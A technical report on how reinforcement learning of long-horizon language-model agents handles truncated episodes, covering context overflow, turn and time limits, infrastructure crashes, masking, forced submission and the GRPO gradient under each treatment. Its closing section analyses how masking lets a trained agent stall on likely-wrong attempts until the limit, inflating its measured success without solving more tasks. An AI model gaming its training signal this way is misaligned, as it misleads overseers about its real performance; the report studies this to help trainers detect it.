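# Truncated episodes and context overflow in reinforcement learning of long-horizon language-model agents

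## How a training episode is truncated and what the update does with it

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and making the actions in the better-scoring attempts more probable. Much of the early work used tasks that the model could answer in a single response, such as maths problems. A language-model agent instead runs in a loop with tools. It acts, reads the result, and acts again, often for dozens of turns. One complete attempt at a task is called an episode, or rollout.

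Every training run has limits on its episodes, because long ones take more memory and time. An episode is truncated when it reaches one of these limits before the agent has submitted its work. It has used at least as much compute as most other episodes and has no proper result, but the training algorithm still needs a reward for it. The trainer's choice of reward affects how long later episodes grow and whether the run stays stable.

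### The loop and its limits

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) describes a coding agent trained at Nebius AI. Each episode starts with the text of a GitHub issue and a sandboxed copy of the repository. At each turn, the model reads the whole history, then writes some reasoning and exactly one command. The environment executes the command and appends the output to the history. The agent has ordinary shell commands, a few search and navigation tools, an edit command, and a submit action, which takes no arguments and ends the episode. A test suite then runs on the agent's patch. Apart from a length penalty, the reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't.

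One of their tasks comes from DeepChem, a Python library for chemistry. A user reports that a dataset of ten rows still gives its size as ten after he removes a row. The reference fix adds one line that sets a flag for the dataset's metadata. An agent might search for the function, open the file, write a short script that reproduces the bug, make the edit, rerun the script and submit. That could take ten turns, or sixty if the agent looks in the wrong place first.

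Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, trained a smaller coding agent with a context limit of 65,536 tokens (64k) and a limit of 60 turns. They count an episode as truncated if it exceeds either limit, and count it only once if it exceeds both. An episode is complete if the agent submits on the last allowed turn. *SWE-Master* (2026), which also describes training a coding agent, includes timeouts as another cause of truncation.

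Context overflow occurs when the history no longer fits the window or the training cap. It is the least obvious of these limits because most of the history is usually text the agent didn't write. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) measured 600 published coding-agent episodes and found that tool outputs made up 66–74% of the transcript's growth. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) found that they made up about 84% of an average turn in a preliminary test with one toolset. The exact share depends on the tools and the model.

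The median output in the *TurnCost* sample was between 118 and 286 tokens, depending on the model and toolset. The average across all turns is higher, about 450 tokens, because edit commands echo back a stretch of the file. If outputs are 70% of the growth, an average turn adds about 650 tokens in total. This is close to the 617 tokens per turn in the plain training run of Tang and colleagues, where the mean episode had 32,212 tokens over 52 turns.

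At 650 tokens a turn, sixty turns fit easily into 64k. A few large outputs change that. The DeepChem file that needs the one-line fix is at least 2,286 lines long, so at an assumed ten tokens a line, printing all of it costs about 23,000 tokens. Here is an invented but realistic budget for an agent that prints the file once and later runs the full test suite (the 3,000 tokens for the opening prompt are also an assumption):

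| What enters the history | Tokens | Running total | Turn reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, tool descriptions, issue | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 15 ordinary turns | 9,750 | 12,750 | 15 |
| Printout of the whole file | 23,000 | 35,750 | 16 |
| 15 ordinary turns | 9,750 | 45,500 | 31 |
| Log of the full test suite | 13,000 | 58,500 | 32 |
| 10 ordinary turns | 6,500 | 65,000 | 42 |
| One more ordinary turn | 650 | 65,650 | 43 |

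The episode overflows the context window on turn 43, 17 turns before the 60-turn limit. Two outputs took up more than half the window. Without them, the agent could have used all 60 turns and ended at 42,000 tokens.

Outputs this big are rare. Kumar and Pandey place large build logs near the ninety-ninth percentile, and the largest outputs in their four groups of episodes ranged from 12,854 to 33,494 tokens. But their corpus excludes every run that reached its iteration limit or that the surrounding software cut off, and those are the runs at issue here. An agent that rereads a long log until it runs out of context wouldn't appear in it.

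Agents that work through screenshots have less room before they reach the token limit. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer desktop, reports that 100 turns of up to 2,048 tokens each, plus a screenshot per turn, can reach roughly 200,000 tokens in its setup, where the hard cap is 144,000.

### From one reward to a gradient

Once a batch of episodes is in, the trainer updates the model with a policy gradient. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model itself, seen as a rule that gives a probability to each next token; $\theta$ stands for its weights. The probability of a whole episode is a product of two kinds of factors, the model's probabilities for its own actions and the environment's probabilities for its responses. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

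$$\log p_\theta(\tau) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) \; + \; \sum_t \log P(o_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$$

Here $\tau$ is the episode, $a_t$ the action at turn $t$, $h_t$ the history up to that point, $z_t$ the state of the environment and $o_{t+1}$ the output that comes back. The second sum does not contain $\theta$. It vanishes when the trainer takes the gradient, and what remains is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\hat{A}(\tau) \sum_t \sum_k \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{t,k} \mid h_t, a_{t,<k})\Big]$$

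where $a_{t,k}$ is the $k$-th token of action $t$, and $\hat{A}$, the advantage, measures how much better the episode did than expected. A positive advantage raises the probability of every token the agent wrote in that episode. A negative one lowers it.

"Than expected" needs a baseline, the value that the trainer subtracts from the reward. The older standard method, PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains a second model for this, a critic that predicts the eventual reward from any point in the episode. The more common choice for language models is now GRPO (group-relative policy optimization), which drops the critic. The trainer runs several episodes on the same task and compares them with each other:

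$$\hat{A}^{(i)} = \frac{R^{(i)} - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R + \delta}$$

$R^{(i)}$ is the reward of episode $i$, $\bar{R}$ is the group's mean reward, $\sigma_R$ is its standard deviation, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Golubev and colleagues use groups of ten. If three of the ten episodes pass the tests, the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.53 and each failure about −0.65. Tang and colleagues subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, which would give +0.7 and −0.3.

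If all ten episodes fail, or all ten pass, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. This happens often. In the plain GRPO run of Tang and colleagues, which used eight episodes per group, every episode failed in 50.9% of the groups and every episode passed in another 7.8%. Only about four groups in ten had both passes and failures, even before the training filters.

The derivation above also explains the loss mask. A language model assigns a probability to every token in its context, including the 23,000 tokens of a file that it merely printed. If the trainer computed the loss over the full sequence, a successful episode would train the model to predict file contents and test logs, as though it had chosen them. So the trainer multiplies the loss at each token by 1 if the agent generated the token and by 0 if it came from the prompt or a tool. Wolfe, in *Agentic RL*,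 an overview of training frameworks for agents, describes this mask as standard. *WebCoder* (2026), on agents that build web interfaces, writes the resulting loss in full:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\sum_u M_u} \sum_u M_u \min\big(\rho_u \hat{A}_u,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_u, 1-\eta, 1+\eta)\,\hat{A}_u\big)$$

$M_u$ is the mask for token $u$. The ratio $\rho_u$ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the episode. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio by more than $\eta$ in a single round of updates. Before the weights change, $\rho_u$ is 1 and the loss has the same gradient as the simpler formula, apart from how it averages over tokens. A trainer can also set $M_u$ to zero for every token in an episode, so that the episode contributes no gradient.

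In the basic group method, $\hat{A}$ has the same value at every token of an episode because the reward depends only on how the episode ends. The tests examine the final state of the repository, and *CUA-Gym* observes that in desktop tasks the result can't be attributed to any single turn. A critic could estimate which turns made success more likely, but without one the trainer applies the same value to everything the agent wrote. If the agent wrote 30% of an average episode of 32,000 tokens, about 9,600 tokens receive the same credit.

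Giving every turn in an episode the same credit is crude. A successful episode can reinforce twenty turns wasted in the wrong directory along with the edit that fixed the bug, and a correct diagnosis becomes less likely next time if the episode containing it failed. With enough episodes the noise should average out, since wasted turns also occur in failures, but Golubev and colleagues still list noisy credit assignment among the main open problems of their method. Any score a truncated episode receives also applies to all of its turns, including early ones that may have been sensible.

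### Termination and truncation

This problem arose in reinforcement learning well before language models. In simulated robotics, researchers routinely stop an episode after a fixed number of steps and reset the simulator. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) pointed out that common implementations treated such a stop like a real ending, such as the robot falling over. They distinguished two situations that call for different remedies.

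In one case, the time limit is part of the task, and only what the agent achieves before the limit counts. The remedy is to tell the agent how much time is left. Their smallest example has two states. The agent can wait in the first for no reward or jump to the second for a reward of 1, but it can't leave the second and gets a reward of -1 on every later step. The best plan is to jump on the last step, which an agent can't learn to do without knowing how much time is left.

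In the other situation the limit is a convenience of training. The task would go on, and the trainer stops it to save time or to collect more varied experience. Here the stop says nothing about how well the agent was doing. If the trainer records it as an ending with zero future reward, the agent learns that states near the cut-off are worthless, when in truth nobody let it continue. The remedy is bootstrapping: at the cut-off, the critic's estimate stands in for the reward that the agent never got to collect. The critic's training target becomes

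$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself ended} \\ r + \gamma\, \hat{v}(s') & \text{otherwise, time-outs included} \end{cases}$$

where $r$ is the reward for the last step, $\hat{v}(s')$ is the critic's estimate for the state the agent had reached, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor at or just below 1.

Whether the trainer treats a cutoff as an ending or bootstraps from it can make a large difference to the agent's behaviour. Pardo and colleagues built a small grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20, and stopped every episode after three steps. When the trainer treated the stop as an ending, the agent always headed for the nearer goal. With bootstrapping, it learned to head for the more valuable goal, even from squares more than three steps away from it. On a simulated one-legged robot, an agent trained with bootstrapping on 200-step episodes could afterwards hop for at least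 a million steps.

For a coding agent, the limit can be partly a training convenience and partly a feature of the task. Tang and colleagues allow 60 turns and 64k tokens in training, to reduce the cost of collecting episodes, but 150 turns and 128k tokens at evaluation. An agent that runs out of turns in training would therefore have had 90 more at evaluation. The larger limit is part of the task because they count an unfinished attempt at evaluation as wrong. Telling the agent about its remaining budget also helps, as the older work would predict. Tang and colleagues' final toolset includes an automatic message that prompts the agent to stop exploring and prepare its submission when turns or context run low.

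Bootstrapping would handle the first kind of limit if there were a critic. Suppose the agent has reproduced the bug and written half of the fix when the context window fills up, and the critic estimates a 0.4 chance of eventual success. With no discount, the target for the last step is then 0.4 instead of 0. Pardo and colleagues caution that this works only if the critic is reliable, and the critic is also an additional model to train. Wolfe reports that the developers of GLM-5.2 nonetheless went back from group comparisons to PPO with a critic for their long coding episodes.

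Group methods have no such estimate. The group mean approximates the chance of solving the task from the first turn, not from the position an episode had reached by turn 43. The trainer could in principle run several continuations from that position and average their results, but this would use the turns and tokens that the limit is meant to save. The trainer therefore has to choose how to treat the truncated episode.

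The simplest way to handle a truncated episode is to score it as a failure, with a reward of zero or less, and train on it like any other. Another is to leave it out of the loss by masking its tokens. Practitioners call this overlong filtering when it covers episodes that reach the length cap, and compact filtering when it also covers those that reach a turn limit or time out. The third option, compaction, applies before the context window overflows. The software around the model replaces the earlier history with a summary, and the agent continues the same episode with its files as it left them.

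## Setting the limits and recording how each episode ended

Whether to fail, mask or summarize a truncated episode depends partly on why it stopped. For example, one agent might rerun the same failing test until it runs out of turns, while another might lose its container on turn five because of a disk fault. Neither submits anything, but the update should discourage only the first agent's behavior.

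### Who or what ended the episode

| Ending | Usual cause | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Submit action | Agent | None |
| Context overflow | Agent | A tool prints far more than the agent could have expected |
| Cap on a single response | Agent | The cap is too low for the reasoning the task needs |
| Turn limit | Agent | Faulty tools return errors and use up turns |
| Wall-clock timeout | Agent or infrastructure | Often unclear without timing data |
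| Environment crash | Infrastructure | The agent's own code exhausts memory or kills a process |

The cap on a single response limits how much the model can write in one turn. If the model is still reasoning when it reaches the cap, it hasn't issued a command, and the surrounding software either ends the episode or lets it try again. *Singularity-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can train other agents, used a cap of 8,192 tokens. The untrained model reached the cap without a tool call at least once in 24 of 100 coding trials, and a badly trained version did so in 74.

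An agent that can run arbitrary code can cause a crash. NVIDIA's *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)*, the documentation for the coding stages of its Nemotron 3 Super model, describes a blocklist of commands, such as `killall`, that could shut down training processes on the same machine. A watchdog stops processes that use too much memory.

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, sort failures by whether the agent or the server caused them. Their agents work in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps that the agent operates by writing Python. If the agent writes an infinite loop and times out, or uses up its own memory allowance, the episode scores 0 like any wrong answer. They drop an episode only if the server reports a server-side fault, for instance when another episode has used up a shared process's memory.

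An episode that crashes through no fault of the agent shouldn't score 0. Suppose six of the eight episodes in a group pass and the other two crash this way. Excluding the crashes leaves six equal rewards, so the group produces no gradient. Counting them as zeros lowers the mean reward from 1 to 0.75. Each success then gets an advantage of +0.25, and each crashed episode gets −0.75 on every token the agent wrote.

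Masking the crashed episodes after computing the mean keeps their tokens from affecting the update, but their rewards still lower the mean, so the six successes keep an advantage of +0.25. Pu and colleagues therefore remove crashed episodes before computing the mean and standard deviation.

Infrastructure faults can affect a substantial share of episodes. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes training crashes that the developers first blamed on the reinforcement learning algorithm, which they spent considerable effort tuning. An audit of early episodes then found that roughly 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent's commands run. Timeouts alone invalidated 6–7% of all episodes, at a time when peak disk usage was about 95%.

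Pu and colleagues report that their early runs levelled off at about 47% of AppWorld tasks because of undetected corruption in the environment. Comparable training recipes reached 73–74% once the servers were stable. They can't say how much of the improvement came from removing false failures and how much from losing fewer episodes. They also didn't log how many episodes they dropped, so the effect of the exclusion rule is unknown.

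Timeouts are the hardest endings to attribute. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, counts timeouts as agent failures. It set aside 141 of 746 failed trials as infrastructure crashes because the agent had never taken a step. Checking whether the agent took a step is easy to automate, but it can't detect a server failure halfway through an episode.

Any automatic rule will misclassify some episodes. If the agent caused a crash and the rule attributes it to the server, a real failure is dropped from the group and the baseline is too high. The opposite mistake adds a false failure to the group.

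Retries can keep some crashes from reaching the trainer. In *Orchard* (2026), a framework for training agents, a sandbox that runs out of resources restarts with more memory and processor capacity. *GLM-5* (2026) describes servers that regularly signal that they are working, so the system can shut down any that stop signaling and send retries elsewhere.

### What to grade when the agent hasn't submitted

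A coding agent's files remain even if it never submits. *Sandman* (2026) describes a production system in which the trainer extracts the agent's changes as a patch when the agent stops, applies the patch in a fresh sandbox and runs the tests. This doesn't require a submit action. When an episode is cut off, the trainer can either grade the files as they are or ignore them and assign a fixed reward.

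*SWE-Master* reports that early in its reinforcement learning, about 20% of episodes ran out of tokens or turns, and all of them scored zero. When the developers tested the patches from these episodes, 24.3% solved the issue, so about one in twenty of all episodes had produced a correct solution that the trainer recorded as a failure. The agents often kept verifying a fix that already worked, or wrote tests so strict that their own correct patch couldn't pass.

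The developers responded with forced submission. When an episode runs out of time, turns or tokens, the software submits the repository as it stands, and the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the agent submitted} \\ 0.5\,r & \text{if it reached a time, turn or token limit} \end{cases}$$

where $r$ is 1 if the patch passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. Container failures and server errors get a loss mask of zero. The developers also exclude episodes with container failures from the reward computation.

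The effect of the half reward depends on the rewards of the other episodes in the group. SWE-Master runs four episodes per task and compares each reward with the mean of the other three. Suppose one agent submits a correct patch, one runs out of turns with a correct patch, and two fail. Under forced submission, the agent that ran out of turns gets an advantage of 0.5 − 0.33 = +0.17. With a reward of zero, it would get −0.33. On an easier task where the other three submit correct patches, its advantage is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The rule therefore discourages overrunning when the other attempts succeed in time, but can still reinforce a slow solution to a hard problem.

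In a comparison by SWE-Master's developers, rewards rose steadily with forced submission. Masking truncated episodes, as the developers of the coding agent DeepSWE had recommended, led to falling rewards and eventually a collapse. The comparison changed the reward and the mask together, so it can't show how much the half reward contributed. SWE-Master's developers suggest that the two projects got different results because their model had already trained extensively on long episodes and their tasks were harder.

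Forced submission didn't teach the agent to finish early. In the final evaluation, the trained agent's episodes clustered at 120–140 turns, close to the limit of 150. During training, the agent had received a count of its remaining turns after every turn.

An agent that answers questions may leave no files to grade. The trainer can then ask for a final answer based on whatever the agent has found. *Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (2026) does this with an agent that searches stored material for up to 20 rounds. The agent goes through the same final step whether it decides it has enough evidence or exhausts its budget. The final answer needs spare context, so the software has to stop the search before the window is full.

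### Limits in real runs

The table gives the limits of several training runs. The last two columns divide the token and time limits by the turn limit, which gives the average tokens and time each turn can use if the episode is to reach the turn limit.

| Run | Tokens | Turns | Time | Tokens per turn | Seconds per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 Super coding (stage 2.2) | 196,608 | 200 | 3,600 s | 983 | 18 |
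| *SWE-Master* | 108K | 150 | 5,400 s | 720 | 36 |
| Tang and colleagues | 65,536 | 60 | Not listed | 1,092 | – |
| Pu and colleagues, coding | 36,864, plus prompt | 80 | 5,400 s | 461 | 68 |
| Pu and colleagues, AppWorld | 32,768, plus prompt | 50 | Not listed | 655 | – |

At the 650 tokens per turn estimated earlier, an agent in Pu and colleagues' coding run would fill its token budget at about turn 57, before reaching the 80-turn limit. An agent in NVIDIA's run would still have tokens left after 200 turns, but it might run out of time. Over 200 turns, its one-hour limit allows an average of 18 seconds per turn for both the model's reasoning and its commands. Three runs of a five-minute test suite would use a quarter of the hour.

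Whether an episode reaches its time limit also depends on how busy the machines are. NVIDIA's setup allows 768 agents to run at once, and the same episode can take longer on a crowded cluster. Token and turn limits don't have this problem. If a timeout counts against the agent, the time limit should be loose enough that a normal episode reaches another limit first.

Capping the length of each tool output can prevent some overflows. Pu and colleagues limit each output to 4,096 tokens. In the previous section's hypothetical budget, this limit would reduce the file printout and the test log from a combined 36,000 tokens to about 8,200. The agent would then reach turn 60 with about 49,000 tokens in its history, although it might spend a few of those turns reading what the cap removed.

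Sometimes the limit is too low. *Rufus-Air* (2026) trained a model on competitive programming problems, each answered in a single response of up to 64K tokens. As responses grew longer, 11–28% of them hit the cap, and the trainer masked them. Doubling the cap to 128K reduced that share to below 0.1%. Training reward had risen from 0.26 to 0.34 over the first 23 steps, and it reached 0.42 by step 34. The drawback of the larger cap was that the trainer also halved the number of problems per batch.

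### Using the limit as part of training

A trainer can also start with a short limit and extend it. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reproduce machine-learning research papers, a task that can take about 12 hours. They allowed two hours per episode in the first stage of reinforcement learning, then four, then six. When time ran out, the software stopped the episode and a judge model scored the code against a detailed rubric.

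The rubric gives partial credit, so an agent that has implemented half of a paper after two hours can score higher than one that has implemented a tenth. With a pass-or-fail test of the whole paper, nearly every episode in the first stage would probably score zero.

On PaperBench, a benchmark of paper reproduction, the average score rose from 55.92 before reinforcement learning to 57.29, 58.65 and 62.59 after the three stages. The last stage brought the largest gain, but by then the model had also had the most training. The reported comparison doesn't include a run that used six hours from the start, so it doesn't show that the gradual schedule was better.

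With limits this short, a high truncation rate is expected. Most episodes ended at the same moment, which overloaded the judge and left other machines idle. Liu and colleagues started the next round's episodes on the idle machines and carried unfinished episodes over.

*Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents T3, a method that stops an episode before it reaches any ordinary limit. T3 is for tasks in which the agent asks questions to find a hidden answer. If the agent loses track of what it has learned, its later questions tend to be useless, so T3 ends the episode when it detects this.

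The theoretical argument concerns training with a critic. Suppose the agent asks a good question $\Delta$ turns before it loses track, then continues for $L$ useless turns. Let $\rho$ be the minimum average fall per turn in the probability it assigns to the true answer, and $\kappa$ the minimum rate at which the critic's estimate falls with that probability. With almost no discounting, the good question's expected advantage is negative whenever

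$$\kappa\rho > \frac{\Delta}{L}$$

If $\kappa\rho$ is 0.1 and the question came two turns before the trouble started, training discourages the question once there are more than 20 useless turns. Ending the episode earlier removes those turns.

The rule for stopping depends on the task:

- In a number-guessing game, T3 stops the episode when a guess contradicts earlier feedback.
- In a puzzle about hidden logic circuits, it stops after three turns that fail to reduce the number of possible circuits.
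- In a game of yes-or-no questions, it stops after five consecutive answers of "unknown".
- In two tasks about film preferences, it stops when the agent's estimate moves away from the truth twice in a row.

Zou and colleagues tested T3 with three training algorithms, and it improved 17 of 18 reported scores. With GRPO, accuracy on the number game rose from 61.26% to 91.36%, consistent with the abstract's claim of gains of up to 30 points. The results table also shows a 41-point gain on film recommendation with GSPO, a relative of GRPO. The abstract reports a reduction in tokens of up to 34%, which matches the circuit task under PPO, where training with T3 reached the same reward with 66.4% as many tokens.

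Stopping episodes at the wrong time can greatly lower the score. On the circuit task, PPO alone scored 61.67%. Ending episodes at random with a probability of 10% per step raised this to 69.00%, so some of T3's benefit there may come just from shorter episodes. Raising the probability to 50% reduced the score to 13.17%.

T3 would be harder to apply to coding, where there is no list of possible answers to narrow down. In the film tasks, the stopping rule also depends on the true answer. Zou and colleagues also tried stopping the yes-or-no game when a question closely resembled an earlier one, which worked about as well as their main rule. Someone training a coding agent could similarly stop episodes when commands repeat, but an agent often has a good reason to rerun a test after an edit.

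Asking the agent whether it is stuck may not help either. In *BAGEN* (2026), models on runs that eventually failed still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of their budget. A clear tool failure is easier to detect. *OpenSearch-VL* (2026) removes the training signal after a fatal tool error and limits the penalty on the valid steps before it.

### Scoring at test time

Evaluations usually have a simpler rule. For example, Epoch AI reports results for DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 coding tasks from Datacurve that is separate from the DeepSWE model. It counts context-window failures and agent timeouts as failed attempts, and it doesn't count errors by the model provider or the infrastructure at all.

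Epoch's rule assigns blame the same way as Pu and colleagues' training rule, but it treats unsubmitted work differently from SWE-Master's. An agent that fixes the bug but runs out of context before submitting could get half a point in SWE-Master's training and nothing under Epoch's rule. Trainers who use forced submission should therefore also track how often the agent submits on its own.

### What to log for each episode

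A later reader can't tell from the reward alone why an episode scored zero. In one *Singularity-Bench* run, faulty health checks cancelled 224 of 455 trials. The training set of 72 episodes included 26 cancelled trials labelled with zero reward. After training, the model solved 9 of 100 coding tasks, down from 33, although the run had other serious faults, including missing tool outputs in the training text.

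*Async-RBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage several tasks at once, records the reason for stopping separately from the score. It keeps unscored runs for review and doesn't count unreviewed ones as zeros. It also has a label for responses that contain no tool call, which can end an episode without a submission or a limit. A training log can follow the same approach:

| Field | Use |
|---|---|
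| Stop reason | Gives a separate truncation rate for each limit, and identifies deliberate early stops and missing tool calls |
| Attributed cause, with the error message | Shows how many episodes the trainer blamed on infrastructure, and lets someone check |
| Limits in force | Explains jumps in the truncation rate after a limit changes |
| Turns, agent tokens and tool tokens | Shows what filled the context window |
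| Longest single response | Reveals a cap that is too low, or reasoning that doesn't end |
| Time spent generating, running tools and waiting | Helps separate a slow agent from a slow server |
| Test result for the final files, even without a submission | Shows how many truncated episodes had already solved the task |
| Final reward and loss mask | Records how the trainer treated the episode |
| Task group, and whether the episode counted in the baseline | Makes it possible to recompute the advantage |
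| Model version and number of retries | Identifies episodes from an older model and crashes that a retry concealed |

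## How each treatment changes the pressure on episode length

An agent that often runs into its limits can earn more reward by submitting better work or by submitting more often. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates the two in the training of Skywork-OR1, a series of models that answer maths and coding problems in a single long response.

For one task, let $p$ be the probability that an episode finishes within the limit, and let $q$ be the mean reward of the episodes that finish. If every truncated episode scores 0, the expected reward is

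$$J = p\,q + (1-p)\cdot 0 = p\,q$$

An agent that finishes 60% of its episodes and solves half of those has an expected reward of 0.30. It can reach 0.36 either by solving 60% of the episodes it finishes or by finishing 72% of its episodes and still solving half of those.

Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report enough figures in *ScienceIDE* to check this on a real agent. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to repair bugs in two scientific simulators, LAPS for plasma and MITgcm for ocean biogeochemistry. Each episode could use up to 50 turns and 65,536 response tokens, and earned a reward between 0 and 1.

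| Run | Finished ($p$) | Reward if finished ($q$) | $p \times q$ | Recorded mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPS, first five steps | 0.605 | 0.683 | 0.413 | 0.427 |
| LAPS, last five steps | 0.934 | 0.883 | 0.825 | 0.828 |
| MITgcm, first five steps | 0.659 | 0.571 | 0.376 | 0.381 |
| MITgcm, last five steps | 0.762 | 0.747 | 0.569 | 0.597 |

The product is slightly too low each time, perhaps because multiplying averages over five steps isn't exact, or because some truncated episodes earned partial credit, but it is close enough to show where the gains came from. On LAPS, $p$ rose by 54% and $q$ by 29%, so finishing more often contributed more, whereas on MITgcm $p$ rose by only 16% and $q$ by 31%. This difference isn't visible from the reward curve alone.

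### The gradient under each treatment

With truncated episodes scored 0, the product rule gives

$$\nabla J = p\,\nabla q + q\,\nabla p$$

The first term improves the episodes that finish. The second makes finishing more likely, and its coefficient, $q$, measures the strength of that pressure. He et al. derive the objective only for a score of 0. The extension to other treatments below is an unpublished calculation made for this report.

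Let $F$ be 1 if an episode finishes and 0 if a limit stops it. The trainer multiplies each episode's advantage by $\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)$, the gradient of the episode's log-probability. Averaging over episodes gives two useful identities:

$$\mathbb{E}[F\,\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)] = \nabla p, \qquad \mathbb{E}[F R\,\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)] = \nabla (p q)$$

They hold because a probability times the gradient of its logarithm equals the gradient of the probability. Finishing and truncation are the only two outcomes, so finished episodes contribute $\nabla p$ and truncated ones contribute $-\nabla p$.

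Suppose the trainer gives every truncated episode a reward of $c$ and subtracts a baseline $b$ from all rewards. The expected gradient is

$$\nabla(pq) - b\,\nabla p - (c-b)\,\nabla p = p\,\nabla q + (q-c)\,\nabla p$$

The baseline cancels. If the trainer masks the truncated episodes, the last term on the left disappears and the baseline no longer cancels:

$$\nabla(pq) - b\,\nabla p = p\,\nabla q + (q-b)\,\nabla p$$

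The two results have the same form, with $b$ in place of $c$. On average, masking a truncated episode has the same effect as giving it a reward equal to the baseline. Its effect therefore depends on which episodes the baseline includes:

| Treatment of truncated episodes | Coefficient of $\nabla p$ | Value at $p=0.625$, $q=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0 | $q$ | 0.60 |
| Score −1 | $1+q$ | 1.60 |
| Masked, baseline from finished episodes only | $0$ | 0 |
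| Masked, baseline counts them as 0 | $(1-p)\,q$ | 0.23 |
| Masked, baseline counts them as −1 | $(1-p)(1+q)$ | 0.60 |

The calculation assumes that the current weights produced the episodes and that the baseline is constant. It also leaves out clipping and division by the standard deviation. A group mean isn't constant, because it includes the episode's own reward. But if the mean is taken over all eight episodes in a group, including that reward shrinks both terms by an eighth and leaves their ratio unchanged.

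Real training runs use several of these treatments. Geng and colleagues count truncated episodes in the baseline and then mask them. They argue that we can't tell from a cutoff whether the earlier tokens were useful, but that the episode's reward is still useful for computing the baseline. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains web research agents, also masks truncated episodes after computing the baseline, but first gives them a negative reward, $-\alpha$. Its coefficient is therefore $(1-p)(\alpha+q)$.

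If the trainer instead grades the work left at the cutoff, and a fraction $s$ of truncated episodes pass, the expected reward is $pq + (1-p)s$ and the gradient becomes

$$p\,\nabla q + (1-p)\,\nabla s + (q-s)\,\nabla p$$

The pressure to finish is now proportional to how much better finished episodes are than unfinished ones. SWE-Master's half reward lowers the coefficient to $q - s/2$. In its early test, 24.3% of truncated patches passed, which makes the coefficient $q - 0.12$, still close to its value under score 0.

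The middle term lets the trainer learn from work done before the cutoff, even if no episode finishes. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) uses this when the model answers several questions in one response. A truncated response keeps the credit for the answers it completed. The group therefore provides a signal as long as its responses differ in the number of correct answers, even if all of them were truncated. Masking truncated responses would discard that signal.

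### A group of eight episodes

Suppose eight agents attempt the same task. Three solve it, two submit a wrong patch, and three run out of turns, so $p$ is 5/8 and $q$ is 3/5. Dividing by the standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, gives these advantages:

| Treatment | Solved (3) | Wrong (2) | Truncated (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Score −1 | +1.15 | 0 | −1.15 |
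| Masked before the baseline | +0.82 | −1.22 | none |
| Masked after the baseline (counted as 0) | +1.29 | −0.77 | none |

If truncated episodes score 0, the update discourages them as much as wrong patches. If they score −1, the group mean happens to be 0, so the update discourages only the truncated episodes, not the wrong patches.

If the trainer masks truncated episodes before computing the baseline, it compares the five finished episodes only with each other. Their advantages sum to zero, so the update creates no overall pressure to finish. A wrong patch now gets an advantage of −1.22 because the average reward in the comparison group is higher.

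If the trainer masks after computing the baseline, the finished episodes keep their advantages from the first row. The update still favors finishing, because three advantages of +1.29 outweigh two of −0.77. The pressure to finish is a fraction $1-p$ of what it would be if truncated episodes were scored 0, which is 37.5% in this group. With 5% truncation, only 5% of that pressure would remain, and the two ways of masking would have almost the same effect.

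The first term of the gradient can also change episode length, so finishing more often doesn't always mean shorter episodes. *Cliff* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, derives a rule for GRPO without masking. A group pushes responses to be longer if its correct ones are longer on average than its incorrect ones, and shorter if they are shorter on average.

Suppose the solved episodes in the example average 36 turns, the wrong ones 24, and the truncated ones 60. If the truncated episodes score 0, the five failures average 45.6 turns, so the group pushes toward shorter episodes. If they are removed before the baseline is computed, the remaining failures average 24 turns and the group pushes toward longer episodes, even though the finished episodes are the same. *Cliff* counts overlength responses as wrong and calls this necessary for stable training.

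### Why a zero coefficient is not neutral

Masking truncated episodes before computing the baseline lets an agent raise its average reward on finished episodes by not finishing the bad ones, even though the masking does not directly reward or punish truncation.

Suppose training causes 40 of 100 attempts at a task to stall until the turn limit when they would otherwise have ended in a wrong submission.

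| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong | 50 | 10 |
| Truncated | 20 | 60 |
| Chance of finishing ($p$) | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Reward if finished ($q$) | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Overall success ($pq$) | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The agent has solved no additional tasks, yet $q$ has doubled. The update favors this outcome because a wrong submission gets a negative advantage and a masked episode gets none. This can happen without the agent planning it, since training only has to make submission less likely in situations where submissions usually fail, such as when tests keep failing after several edits.

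Suppose an agent's current work has a probability $r$ of being correct. Submitting it gives an expected advantage of $r-b$, where $b$ is the baseline, and letting a masked episode run out gives 0. The update therefore favors submitting only if $r$ exceeds $b$. If truncated episodes stay in the loss with a score of $c$, the update favors submitting only if $r$ exceeds $c$.

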